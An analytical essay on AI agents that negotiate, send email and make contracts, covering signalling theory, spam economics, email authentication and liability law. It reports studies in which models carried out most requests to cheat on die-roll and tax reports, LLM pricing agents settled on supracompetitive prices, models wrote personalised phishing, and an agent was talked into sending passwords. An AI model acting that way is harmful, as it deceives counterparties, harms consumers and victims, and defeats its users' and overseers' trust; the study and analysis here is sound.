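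The safest way to keep the limit private is to keep it out of the model's context. The model could bargain towards a target of $75 while the software stores the $100 limit and checks every acceptance against it, which would also prevent the model from going over budget. If the firm won't go as low as $75, the software could raise the target in steps or ask the caterer. She might lose a little time, and occasionally a deal with an impatient seller.

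### How delegation affects honesty

Many users will tell an agent to get the best price it can, though few would tell it to lie. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of an instruction affects cheating. Participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others delegated the reports to a machine. When they had to specify what it should report for each roll, about 75% chose honesty, compared with about 15% when they only set a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

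The dial let people profit from cheating without asking for it. The instruction "get the best price" works similarly because it leaves the methods to the agent. Participants who wrote their instructions in ordinary language were more honest than those who used the dial, and only about 25% of those who wrote instructions asked for any cheating. A slider from "friendly" to "lowest price" on an agent's settings page might therefore invite more dishonesty than an empty text box.

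The researchers then gave the written requests to AI agents. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second task, declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. People acting as agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. An employee asked to invent a rival offer may object, giving the person who asked a chance to reconsider, but the models in this study rarely objected.

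Warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness, and it worked best at the end of the user's instructions. For a bargaining agent, the equivalent would be a separate rule against each lie the developer could think of, such as inventing rival offers or misstating an item's condition.

These results only partly apply to bargaining. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The tasks also had no counterparty who might check a claim or walk away. What counted as cheating was clear in the tasks, whereas reasonable people disagree about bluffing. When participants could pick an agent by its record, they preferred dishonest ones, which is worrying for a market in agents because a developer whose agent never deceives anyone may lose customers to one whose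 agent reports better prices.

### Deals that weren't worth the trouble

A hopeful view of bargaining between agents draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining took no effort, people would make every deal that left them better off. In practice, they have to find each other, exchange messages and agree terms, and many deals aren't worth that effort. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could dramatically reduce it.

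Suppose a used keyboard is worth $8 to its owner and $20 to someone across town, so a sale would create a surplus of $12. If each of them has to spend twenty minutes on messages and values their time at $30 an hour, the sale takes $20 worth of their time and isn't worth making. It becomes worthwhile if two agents can arrange it for a few cents. Anthropic's market is consistent with this, since few people would haggle over items with a median price of $12, and 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. However, the company had no comparison group that traded without agents, and it gave everyone money to spend, so the experiment can't show how many deals the agents added.

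By this argument, even a weak agent can be worth having. If the caterer bargains for herself and gains $20 on each of three deals, she gains $60. An agent that gets her only $12 a deal gains her the same amount over five deals and saves her time. The $8 she loses on a deal by settling at $88 instead of $80 goes to the hire firm, so the total surplus is still $40.

Customers may lose repeatedly to firms with better agents, because firms have more to gain from improving them. If a better agent gains $8 a deal, it is worth $40 a year to someone who makes five deals a year and $80,000 to a firm that makes 10,000. The firm will pay for the best model and test its instructions carefully, while most of its customers won't. Zhu and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch between shoppers with small models on their phones and merchants with large ones in data centres.

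Competition can protect a weak bargainer. If five firms want the caterer's order and their costs are all about $60, one of them will probably quote close to that, and her agent only has to wait for all five quotes and pick the lowest. Agents in Microsoft's simulated market rarely waited for every quote.

### High prices without an agreement

This protection fails if the five firms stop competing. In tacit collusion, sellers keep their prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to match any cut. If all five firms quote $95, the caterer's agent cannot find a better offer. It will report a price below her limit, and she will gain $5 instead of nearly $40.

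Software could make collusion easier, since it can watch rivals' prices constantly and respond at once. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Margins rose at stations with competitors, but in markets with two or three stations, they rose only where every station had adopted the software. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pricing agents built on language models compete in a simulated market, and the agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

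Köbis and colleagues also write that a rental-pricing algorithm engaged in unlawful price-fixing. They cite the US Justice Department's August 2024 announcement of its lawsuit against the software company RealPage. The announcement is evidence of an accusation, not of a court's finding.

It is less clear that collusion would spread to prices that agents negotiate by email. Petrol stations display their prices, so a rival notices a cut immediately. A hire firm that offers the caterer a discount in a private email can win her order without its competitors knowing, which makes high prices hard to sustain. Discounts would be less secret if all five firms used an agent from the same provider and the provider used what it learned from one firm's deals to advise the others. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that outcomes like these depend on design choices. A provider could keep each firm's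 negotiations separate, and a regulator could require it to.

### When asking for a quote costs nothing

Shahidi and colleagues also name price obfuscation and congestion as problems, and treat the overall effect on welfare as an open research question.

Obfuscation means making prices hard to compare. A hire firm could quote $70 and add a $25 cleaning charge on the last page of its terms. An agent that compares only the quoted prices would choose the first firm over one that charges $80 for everything. Few people read the terms of every offer, but a careful agent could do so in seconds, so agents might make this trick less profitable. Firms could respond with charges that depend on details the agent doesn't know, such as how many plates will come back chipped.

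The ease of sending enquiries makes extra deals possible, but it also causes congestion. A couple planning a wedding might write to five caterers themselves, because each email takes some effort, while their agent can write to fifty. If every couple does this, each caterer receives ten times as many enquiries for the same number of weddings, and the chance that any one of them becomes a booking falls from one in five to one in fifty. Until now, a page of thoughtful questions about the food has been a fairly good sign that a couple was serious, but it is a weaker sign if an agent can write it. A caterer could have her own agent answer every enquiry, or ask for a small deposit before she prepares a menu.

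## What a message proves when writing it costs almost nothing

When a couple writes a page of careful questions to a caterer themselves, they send what economists call a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is informative when it is worth sending only for people who have the quality it is meant to show. Suppose a couple values the half hour it takes to write the letter at $15, and the caterer's answer is worth $40 to a serious couple but $3 to a merely curious one. Only the serious couple will write, so a careful letter shows that the couple is serious. If an agent reduces the cost of writing to a cent, both couples will write.

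Even before agents, some couples who were only curious wrote long, careful letters. Suppose 20 of every 100 couples are serious, and all 20 write careful letters, as do 8 of the other 80. A couple that sends a careful letter then has a 71% chance of being serious. If agents write careful letters for all 100 couples, the chance falls to 20%, the same as before the caterer reads the letter.

Many messages are just as believable when they take almost no effort to write. When a client asks to move the tasting to Friday, the caterer can believe she wants Friday, whoever wrote the email, because the client has no reason to ask for a day she doesn't want. Messages meant to show interest, ability or sincerity become less convincing, because the sender would like to claim these qualities whether or not the claim is true.

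### When sending pays

If r is the response rate, v the value of a response to the sender and c the cost of a message, sending pays when

r · v > c

The break-even response rate is c/v, where c is the cost of a message and v is the value of a response. If a response is worth $50 and a message costs $2 to write by hand, the sender breaks even when 4% of recipients respond. At one cent a message, the sender breaks even at 0.02%, or one response in 5,000 messages.

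The sender's calculation leaves out the recipients' time. If the other 4,999 people each spend five seconds dismissing the message, they lose about seven hours in total so that the sender can break even.

Cheap messages can also replace more effective ones. Digital Applied's *AI SDR Real Performance* (2026) compares 50,000 AI-written cold emails (sales messages to strangers) with 50,000 human-written ones sent to similar recipients. The AI-written emails got replies 4.1% of the time, and the human-written ones 5.2%. With the costs and the $50 value above, a human-written email would earn 60 cents on average and an AI-written one $2.04, so a firm would earn more by sending the less effective email. The AI-written emails also booked fewer meetings (0.7% against 1.1%), and 8% of them were flagged as spam, compared with 3%, which could make it harder for the sender to reach anyone later. Digital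 Applied is a marketing firm reporting its own data.

Falling response rates won't necessarily reduce the volume of cold email. TechRound, citing the email company Instantly, reports that replies fell from 8.5% in 2019 to 3.43% in 2026. Mobilo credits the same 3.43% to a different company, Woodpecker, and gives 5.1% for 2024. A mix-up seems more likely than two companies arriving at the same figure. Digital Applied also found no change over the past year in replies to human-written emails, so the size of any decline is uncertain. Even if 3.43% is right, the rate would have to fall about another 170-fold before a one-cent email stopped being profitable.

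### How much of the mail models write

The best measurements of how much email AI writes are of spam. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI models wrote 51% of spam in April 2025 (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a scammer typically poses as a boss or supplier to get money. Detectors of AI-written text make many mistakes, so the team calibrated theirs on email from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written.

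These percentages don't show that the amount of spam doubled. Attackers mostly used models to remove mistakes and produce several versions of one message, while keeping their old tactics. The sample contained only malicious email that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show how much ordinary mail models write or how much AI-written spam got through. The pitches that flooded Voorhees' inbox in 2026 fit the break-even calculation, but they are one editor's experience.

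Models also make it easy to mention personal details, which used to suggest that a sender knew the recipient or had at least looked them up. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested personalised phishing emails on about 7,700 people during a university's phishing training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, then used freely available models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, to write a message based on the results. The click rate was 3.9% for generic phishing emails, 10.0% for the automatically personalised ones and 24.2% for emails that people had personalised by hand.

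At about three cents an email, automatic personalisation cost roughly 50 cents for each extra click. Human effort still made a phishing email more than twice as effective, which models had not matched. But a recipient who sees her own research mentioned can no longer infer that a person took the trouble to read it. The experiment measured only clicks, and some people who click would stop before entering a password.

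### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Job applications give the clearest evidence that a signal has weakened, because researchers can compare what applicants wrote with whom employers hired. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Employers on the site receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business).

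The researchers used a model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to how closely it addressed the job. Before language models became widespread, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job. Employers therefore had good reason to care about proposals, even though they took under two minutes to write on average.

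In applications from after March 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's score was worth only $14.85. This understates the change because the scores had also spread out, and the value of each point on the scale fell from about $9 to about $3. Better proposals no longer predicted that a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, higher scores went with less effort.

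Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. Employers were very slightly better off, because the able workers they lost were also more expensive and wages fell by 5%. This is an extreme case, because employers in the real data still gave proposals some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform for 2023, around the launch of its AI tool. They measured tailoring by shared keywords instead of a model's score. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a response from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. Workers who had always written careful letters therefore got less credit for them. But the tool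 helped weak writers most, and some of them may have been good programmers whom employers had overlooked because of their letters.

The two papers studied the same website, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Labor market signals* (2026), models improved applicants' letters, but the applicants didn't get more interviews because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave less weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued a good human-written letter more. A good letter would therefore remain a useful signal for people who write their own, if they could prove they had written it.

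Effort may still matter when a model writes the first draft. Most workers on Freelancer.com sent the tool's letters with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer than usual on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted applications. Workers may have edited more when a job suited them, so editing may not have caused all of the difference.

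### What recipients think of AI-written messages

Recipients judge senders harshly for using AI, but only if they know about it. In the first of two experiments in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), 647 American adults read a thank-you email from a friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or feedback from a colleague, according to PsyPost. Some were told that a person had written the message, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing, as in ordinary life.

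Molnar reports in The Conversation that readers who knew AI had written the message called the sender lazy or insincere. Readers who were told nothing about the author were as positive as those who were told the author was human. Frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than people who never used it.

A sender who doesn't disclose using AI therefore gets credit for work that a model did, while one who does is trusted less. There is good evidence for this loss of trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust in people and organisations. A survey of 1,100 professionals found a similar effect in the workplace, according to ScienceBlog's *Too much AI in work emails makes bosses seem insincere*. AI made managers' emails look more professional, but managers who relied on it heavily seemed less sincere.

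Workers tolerate AI in routine messages but judge it harshly in performance reviews or sympathy emails, according to USC Marshall, the business school that employs Peter Cardon, a co-author of that survey. This fits the signalling argument, since a condolence message mainly shows the sender's effort, which readers don't look for in a parking reminder.

The unsuspecting readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiments seem to have behaved differently from the employers on Freelancer.com, who discounted tailored letters without knowing which ones AI had written. Practice may explain the difference. An employer compares dozens of letters at once and later finds out how the worker performed, while someone who gets a single kind email from a friend has nothing to compare it with. Cui and colleagues found that experienced employers changed their behaviour more than inexperienced ones. As personal agents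 spread, most people may learn in the same way. Zhu and Molnar's paper came out in January 2025, well before Muse, dots and Duet.

### Agents that keep answering each other

When writing takes almost no effort, the usual reason for a conversation to end also disappears. People stop exchanging thanks because they have other things to do. An agent whose job is to answer every message may reply to "Thanks, all settled!" with "You're welcome, let us know if anything changes", and the other agent may reply to that too.

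*Agents of Chaos* documents such a reply loop. The researchers got two of their agents to answer each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of words by which AI companies charge. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, it would have cost 30 cents.

Loops can cost much more if the agents reread the whole thread before each reply. If every message is m tokens long, n messages require them to read about

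m · n² / 2

tokens in total. A thousand messages of 200 tokens would come to 100 million tokens, or $500 at the same price, and at one message a minute the agents would get there in under 17 hours. Many providers charge less for rereading text they have just processed, so the real bill would probably be smaller. A loop can do other damage by burying a message that matters or by making a new promise in each round.

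If agents ignored every message marked as automatic, as auto-responders do, a dot could no longer settle a refund with a shop's agent. Many auto-responders also limit how often they reply to the same person, and a similar rule would suit agents better. Two agents could exchange perhaps ten messages before a person has to look at the thread. The software around the model should count the messages, because each reply can seem reasonable to a model that considers only the latest one. A limit on one side would end the loop, unless the other agent is set to follow up on unanswered mail.

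### Three questions in "who sent this?"

Suppose the hire firm gets an email from the caterer's address ordering dishes for $88. Before sending them, the firm may want to know which domain the email came from, whether an agent wrote it and which one, and whether the caterer authorised the order. Email has good tools for checking the domain, but almost none for checking who wrote the message or whether the caterer authorised it.

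The domain is the part of an address after the @ sign. Its owner can publish three kinds of record that let other mail servers check a message:

- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers allowed to send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks it against a return address that most people never see, so a message can pass SPF and still show a forged "From" line.
- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature. A valid one shows that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
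- *DMARC* connects these checks to the "From" line. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one the reader sees. The owner can also ask other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Together they make it hard to forge mail from a well-run domain, but they don't show whether the sender is honest. A scammer can register a domain that resembles the caterer's and pass all three. "Dan", who talked Varonis' test agent into sending him passwords, wrote from an outside Gmail address, so his email would presumably have passed too. If the caterer's agent sends from her account, its messages carry the same valid signature as messages she types herself or messages sent by a thief who has her password.

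Giving the agent its own address would help show which agent wrote a message. The hire firm could then tell the agent's messages from hers, and she could close that address without losing her own. The agent could also be identified in an email's headers, the lines of technical information that travel with it. Cloudflare's *Email agent*, a guide for developers, describes software that adds an agent's name and ID to the headers of every message it sends. The developer can also have the software sign these headers with a secret that only the sending side holds. The sender's software can then check that a reply belongs to a conversation its own agent started, but the hire firm can't verify the signature, and anyone could put the same name in a header.

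If the domain's DKIM signature covered those headers, the hire firm would know that the domain's owner vouched for the label, but would still have to trust the owner to label agents truthfully.

| What the hire firm sees | Which domain? | Which agent? | On whose authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passes DMARC | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| It also comes from an address reserved for one agent | Shown | Shown, if the owner keeps to that | Not shown |
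| Agent's name in an unsigned header | Not shown | Claimed | Not shown |
| "I am an AI agent acting for the caterer" | Not shown | Claimed | Claimed |
| Statement signed by the caterer, naming the agent and its limits | Not needed | Shown, if the agent can prove it is the one named | Shown, if the firm knows her key |

Payment mandates are meant to provide such a statement for purchases. For other messages, the hire firm can best check by phoning the caterer on a number it already has, but the few minutes that takes are hardly worth it for an $88 order.

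### Two emails to Bruce Schneier

In September 2026 Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published two emails he received from senders who said they were AI agents, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

The first sender called itself an autonomous instance of Claude. It wrote that someone had given it a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to reach $10, and had forbidden it to use its operator's identity or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked. It said it had set up its own mail server without buying a domain, and that six of its seven messages had been accepted. It said it had earlier been blocked by CAPTCHAs, its server's lack of reputation, accounts that were too new and payments that took days to clear, but never by identity checks.

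The second sender reported a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, 8 had put instructions in the form to catch bots. The sender's email came through a relay on another domain because most providers refused mail from its own server. It invited Schneier to verify it on its website.

He could use authentication to find out which domain had handled each email, but his readers can't check even that because he published only the text. For the second email, the domain would be the relay's. The website might show that whoever runs it also wrote the email, but a person could run the site as easily as an agent could.

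Nothing in the emails proves that agents wrote them. When a reader suggested that the senders might be people pretending to be AI, Schneier answered, "Possibly. Both of them read like AI speak." Style is weak evidence that an agent acted on its own, because anyone can ask a model to write such an email and then send it themselves.

As for authority, the first sender says it has an operator but was told not to use the operator's identity, and the second names nobody. If either email had contained an offer or a threat, Schneier wouldn't have known who was responsible for it.

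He could still use the contents. The second sender says it published its tool and most of its data, so anyone could repeat the survey, regardless of who did it first. Readers need to trust the source of a claim much less when they can check it than when it is a promise.

The first sender also complains that "there is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". It writes that websites turned it away whether or not it said it was an AI, so agents have every incentive to hide what they are. The claim is unverified, but Zhu and Molnar's results suggest a similar incentive in email. Agents would have more reason to disclose what they are if it brought some benefit, such as faster replies from a shop's agent.

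### Who should pay for a stranger's message

Email is cheap because recipients bear most of the cost in attention. Proposals to fix this move some of the cost elsewhere.

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle tied to the message and recipient before sending each email. The puzzle would take a few seconds to solve and an instant to check, so it would barely slow someone who sends 20 emails a day but would greatly slow someone who sends millions.

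It is difficult to choose how hard to make the puzzle. If an hour on one processor costs a bulk sender four cents, a ten-second puzzle adds about a hundredth of a cent per message. Restoring the old cost of $2 would take 50 hours of computing for every email, including the ones the caterer sends from her phone. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton concluded in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that no puzzle could stop spammers without also hampering legitimate senders, partly because spammers could use hijacked computers.

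A payment is easier to set. A five-cent stamp would raise the break-even response rate from 0.02% to 0.12%. That would end the most indiscriminate mail but hardly affect a seller who gets replies 4% of the time or a scammer who expects to steal thousands. A shop would also have to pay $500 to send a newsletter to 10,000 customers who had asked for it.

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable payment in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004). A sender who isn't on the recipient's contact list puts a small sum, or bond, in escrow. The recipient can keep it if the message wasted her time or let it go back to the sender. The sender knows what is in the message before the recipient reads it, so a sender who expects to annoy her has a reason not to write.

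Suppose the caterer asks for a $2 bond and keeps it for 90% of bulk sales emails and, by mistake, for 1 in 50 honest enquiries. An honest couple then pays four cents on average. A bulk sender pays $1.80 on average, plus one cent for writing, which raises the break-even response rate back to about 3.6%. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash show that in some cases this leaves recipients better off than a free filter that never makes a mistake, because a filter can only block bad messages while a bond can also encourage good ones. But the scheme needs a payment system that everyone's mail provider supports. A recipient could also tell her agent to keep every bond, though new clients would soon stop writing to her.

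The other remedies judge the sender instead of charging for the message.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | What it does to a legitimate stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | All senders, most of all those with slow devices | Delays the message |
| Stamp | All senders, in proportion to volume | Charges a little, even for welcome mail |
| Refundable bond | Senders of unwelcome mail | Requires money up front and trust in the recipient |
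| Reputation | Newcomers | Holds the message back until the sender has a history |
| Verified identity | Senders, in paperwork and privacy | Rules out anonymous messages |
| List of known contacts | People not on the list | Blocks the message |

Recipients already rely heavily on reputation to judge senders. Mail providers track which domains and servers send spam, and employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' reputation scores when cover letters became less useful. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's score and a response from the employer grew 22% stronger, and they warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. It may not favour the most able workers, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could see about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

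Verified identity would make it harder for senders who misbehave to return under a new name, and a provider could limit how many messages each verified person's agents send. But verification doesn't show that a message is welcome, and a verified sender can still include hostile instructions. It would also deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as an employee reporting a health violation in a caterer's kitchen.

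### The legitimate stranger

Accepting mail only from known contacts takes little effort and stops nearly all unwanted mail, except messages sent from a contact's stolen account. The caterer can't do this, because new clients are strangers when they first write. Strangers send many other useful messages. A researcher might ask for a copy of a paper, a neighbour might write to say they have found a lost dog, or a reader might point out a mistake.

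This objection applies to some degree to every remedy above, including a small payment. A $2 bond means little to a couple planning a $3,000 wedding but may be half a day's income for a student in a poor country. But free email also excludes strangers once there is too much of it, because recipients stop reading mail from people they don't know. A fair comparison is with the crowded inbox, where an honest stranger may already have little chance of an answer.

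If the caterer leaves the choice to her agent, the model's preferences among strangers also matter. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor whom strangers ask for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. The models approved every request when they considered them one at a time, so the researchers let each model grant only one of several requests that differed in the requester's country or academic rank.

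GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, largely because their countries were poorer. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured people from the Global North regardless of their countries' income. Most of the models preferred PhD candidates to undergraduates, postdocs and professors, though the small models' choices among ranks also depended on the order of the options. The forced choice was artificial, since a professor can send an article to everyone who asks. But an agent that shows its user only ten of two hundred messages from strangers does have to choose, so a student's chance of being read could depend on which model the professor uses.

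The caterer can reduce that risk by deciding for herself how her agent chooses which enquiries to show her. It could show her every first enquiry that gives a date, a number of guests and a budget, however well or badly the couple writes. If there are still too many, she could let couples choose between leaving a refundable deposit and phoning her during a set hour, so that those who can't spare the money can call instead. The phone option will work only as long as agents don't make the calls.

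## Who answers for what an agent agrees to

Suppose the caterer tells her agent to buy ten warming trays from a supplier that also uses an agent. The supplier's agent quotes for 100 trays at $60 each, and hers replies "Agreed" and signs her name. Her agent has agreed to spend $6,000 instead of the $600 she intended, and nobody at either firm has read the exchange. Whether she has to pay depends on whether the emails made a contract and whether the law lets her undo her agent's mistake. If it doesn't, the remaining question is who should bear the loss.

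### Whether "Agreed" makes a contract

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under the act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* uses nearly the same wording.

The Act also makes an electronic record attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comment, a person's acts include what her software does as her tool. The comment gives the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low and puts its owner's name on the order. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing such an order to the machine.

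The caterer's emails therefore probably made a contract. For a sale of goods worth $500 or more, American law generally requires a signed record that states the quantity. Emails can meet this requirement. Hers state a quantity of 100, which works against her, and the name her agent typed can serve as her signature.

The caterer could argue that the message wasn't her act, because she had asked for ten. The drafters wrote that when machines make a contract, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". That suits software that reorders stock at a level its owner has chosen. The caterer didn't program the language model and never chose the number 100. But she chose to use the model for ordering, and the supplier had only her email to rely on, so a court would probably hold her to the order.

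The Act also covers mail that an agent hides. An email normally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such mail, even if no individual knows it is there. If the supplier writes "Tell us by Friday if 100 is wrong" and the caterer's agent archives the message, she has still received it. Siegler's joke excuse, that his agent didn't flag an email, wouldn't help him much against a contract deadline.

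### Why software is not an agent in the legal sense

Suppose the caterer had sent an employee to buy the trays. Under agency law, he could bind her to a contract in two ways. He has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes she wants, judging by her words and conduct. He has *apparent authority* if her words or conduct give the supplier good reason to believe he may act for her. If she told him to buy ten trays and he ordered 100, he would have no actual authority for that order. It would bind her only if he had apparent authority, for example because she had paid for large orders he placed before. Otherwise the supplier could hold him liable for its loss, because he claimed authority he didn't have.

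Under agency law, a computer program can't be an agent as an employee can, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, owes them loyalty and can be sued. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

A federal appeals court took a similar view of a shopping agent in August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (Smith, 2026). But the statute was about computer hacking, not contracts. Smith noted that there was little or no case law on how to assign responsibility for AI agents, and he left open whether their makers could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence).

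Treating software as a tool is worse for the user than applying agency law. If an employee exceeds his instructions, the supplier has to show why it was entitled to rely on him, whereas if a tool does so, the contract binds the user unless she finds a reason to escape it. Courts could soften this by borrowing the apparent authority test, which asks what the caterer's conduct had led the supplier to expect. That would help her if she had always ordered ten, but less so with a new supplier, because someone who lets an agent write from her own address and sign her name gives strangers good reason to rely on it.

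### Whether she can undo the mistake

The error rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects people who deal with someone else's electronic agent more than people who use one. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must promptly notify the other party, return the goods or follow its reasonable instructions about them, and not have used them.

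This rule would probably release the caterer if she had typed 100 instead of 10 into the supplier's order page herself, and the supplier's software had accepted the order without a confirmation screen. It doesn't cover a mistake by her own agent, which the official comment calls a system error, or a typing error in her instructions to that agent. She therefore loses this protection by delegating the order.

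A second rule applies if the two firms have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as repeating every quantity back. The caterer can cancel if her side followed the procedure, the supplier's side didn't, and following it would have revealed the error.

Without such an agreement, she has to rely on the general law of mistake. American courts sometimes release a party from her own mistake about something basic to the deal, mainly when the other side had reason to know of it or when enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. If the caterer has bought ten trays a month for two years, an order for 100 should make the supplier suspect a mistake. If her agent's first email asked for ten, the supplier's records show the discrepancy. But if this is her first order and the number ten appears nowhere in the emails, the supplier had no reason to suspect anything.

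It is unclear what a supplier "knows" when only its software has read the emails. Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and upheld the trades. That approach relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same input in the same way. A language model may answer the same email differently on two occasions, and its developer knows nothing about the caterer. A court could instead ask what a sensible supplier would have noticed if a person had read the emails. Otherwise firms could avoid knowing about their customers' mistakes by leaving the reading to software.

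The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. The text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. It attributes an automated act to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, and an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to prevent this. An optional article then limits what the other side may do with the act. The supplier may not rely on the order if both of these are true:

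- the caterer could not reasonably have expected her agent to place it, and
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The second condition resembles the American law of mistake. The first could work against users, because everyone knows that language models make errors, and a supplier could argue that the caterer should have expected one sooner or later. If courts accepted that, the article would protect hardly anyone, and even fewer people as agents' failures became better known. A better test is whether she could have expected this kind of order, for ten times the quantity the firm had always supplied.

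A British or European consumer who bought the trays online for private use could usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. The caterer is buying for her business, so she doesn't have that right. She can protect herself better by agreeing with the supplier beforehand that orders above $1,000 are binding only after a named person confirms them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for this purpose, drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May draft.

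In practice, her best remedy is to write to the supplier quickly. If she does so before it has packed the trays, cancelling costs it very little, and it may prefer keeping a loyal customer to going to court.

### When the firm's own chatbot is wrong

Firms have also tried to avoid responsibility for their software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

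In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

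The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns careless misinformation rather than a contract made by software. Its reasoning also depends on the customer having reasonably relied on what the company told them. In December 2023 a man got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. He didn't get the car, and he could hardly have claimed that he believed the offer.

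The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, took a similar position to the tribunal in its 2026 guidance for businesses. A firm is as responsible for an AI agent that deals with its customers as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The authority can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, which gives them a reason to test their agents. But consumer law won't help the caterer with her trays, because she bought them as a business.

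### Payment records as evidence of authority

Several payment systems now produce a record that the caterer signs before the purchase, which would help in an argument over what she authorised.

Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies. In that version, a user who is present signs a *cart mandate*, which the shop has also signed and which lists the exact items and price. A user who will be absent signs an *intent mandate* beforehand, with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The card network and the bank receive a separate *payment mandate*, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The signatures are cryptographic, so anyone who receives a mandate can detect changes made after it was signed.

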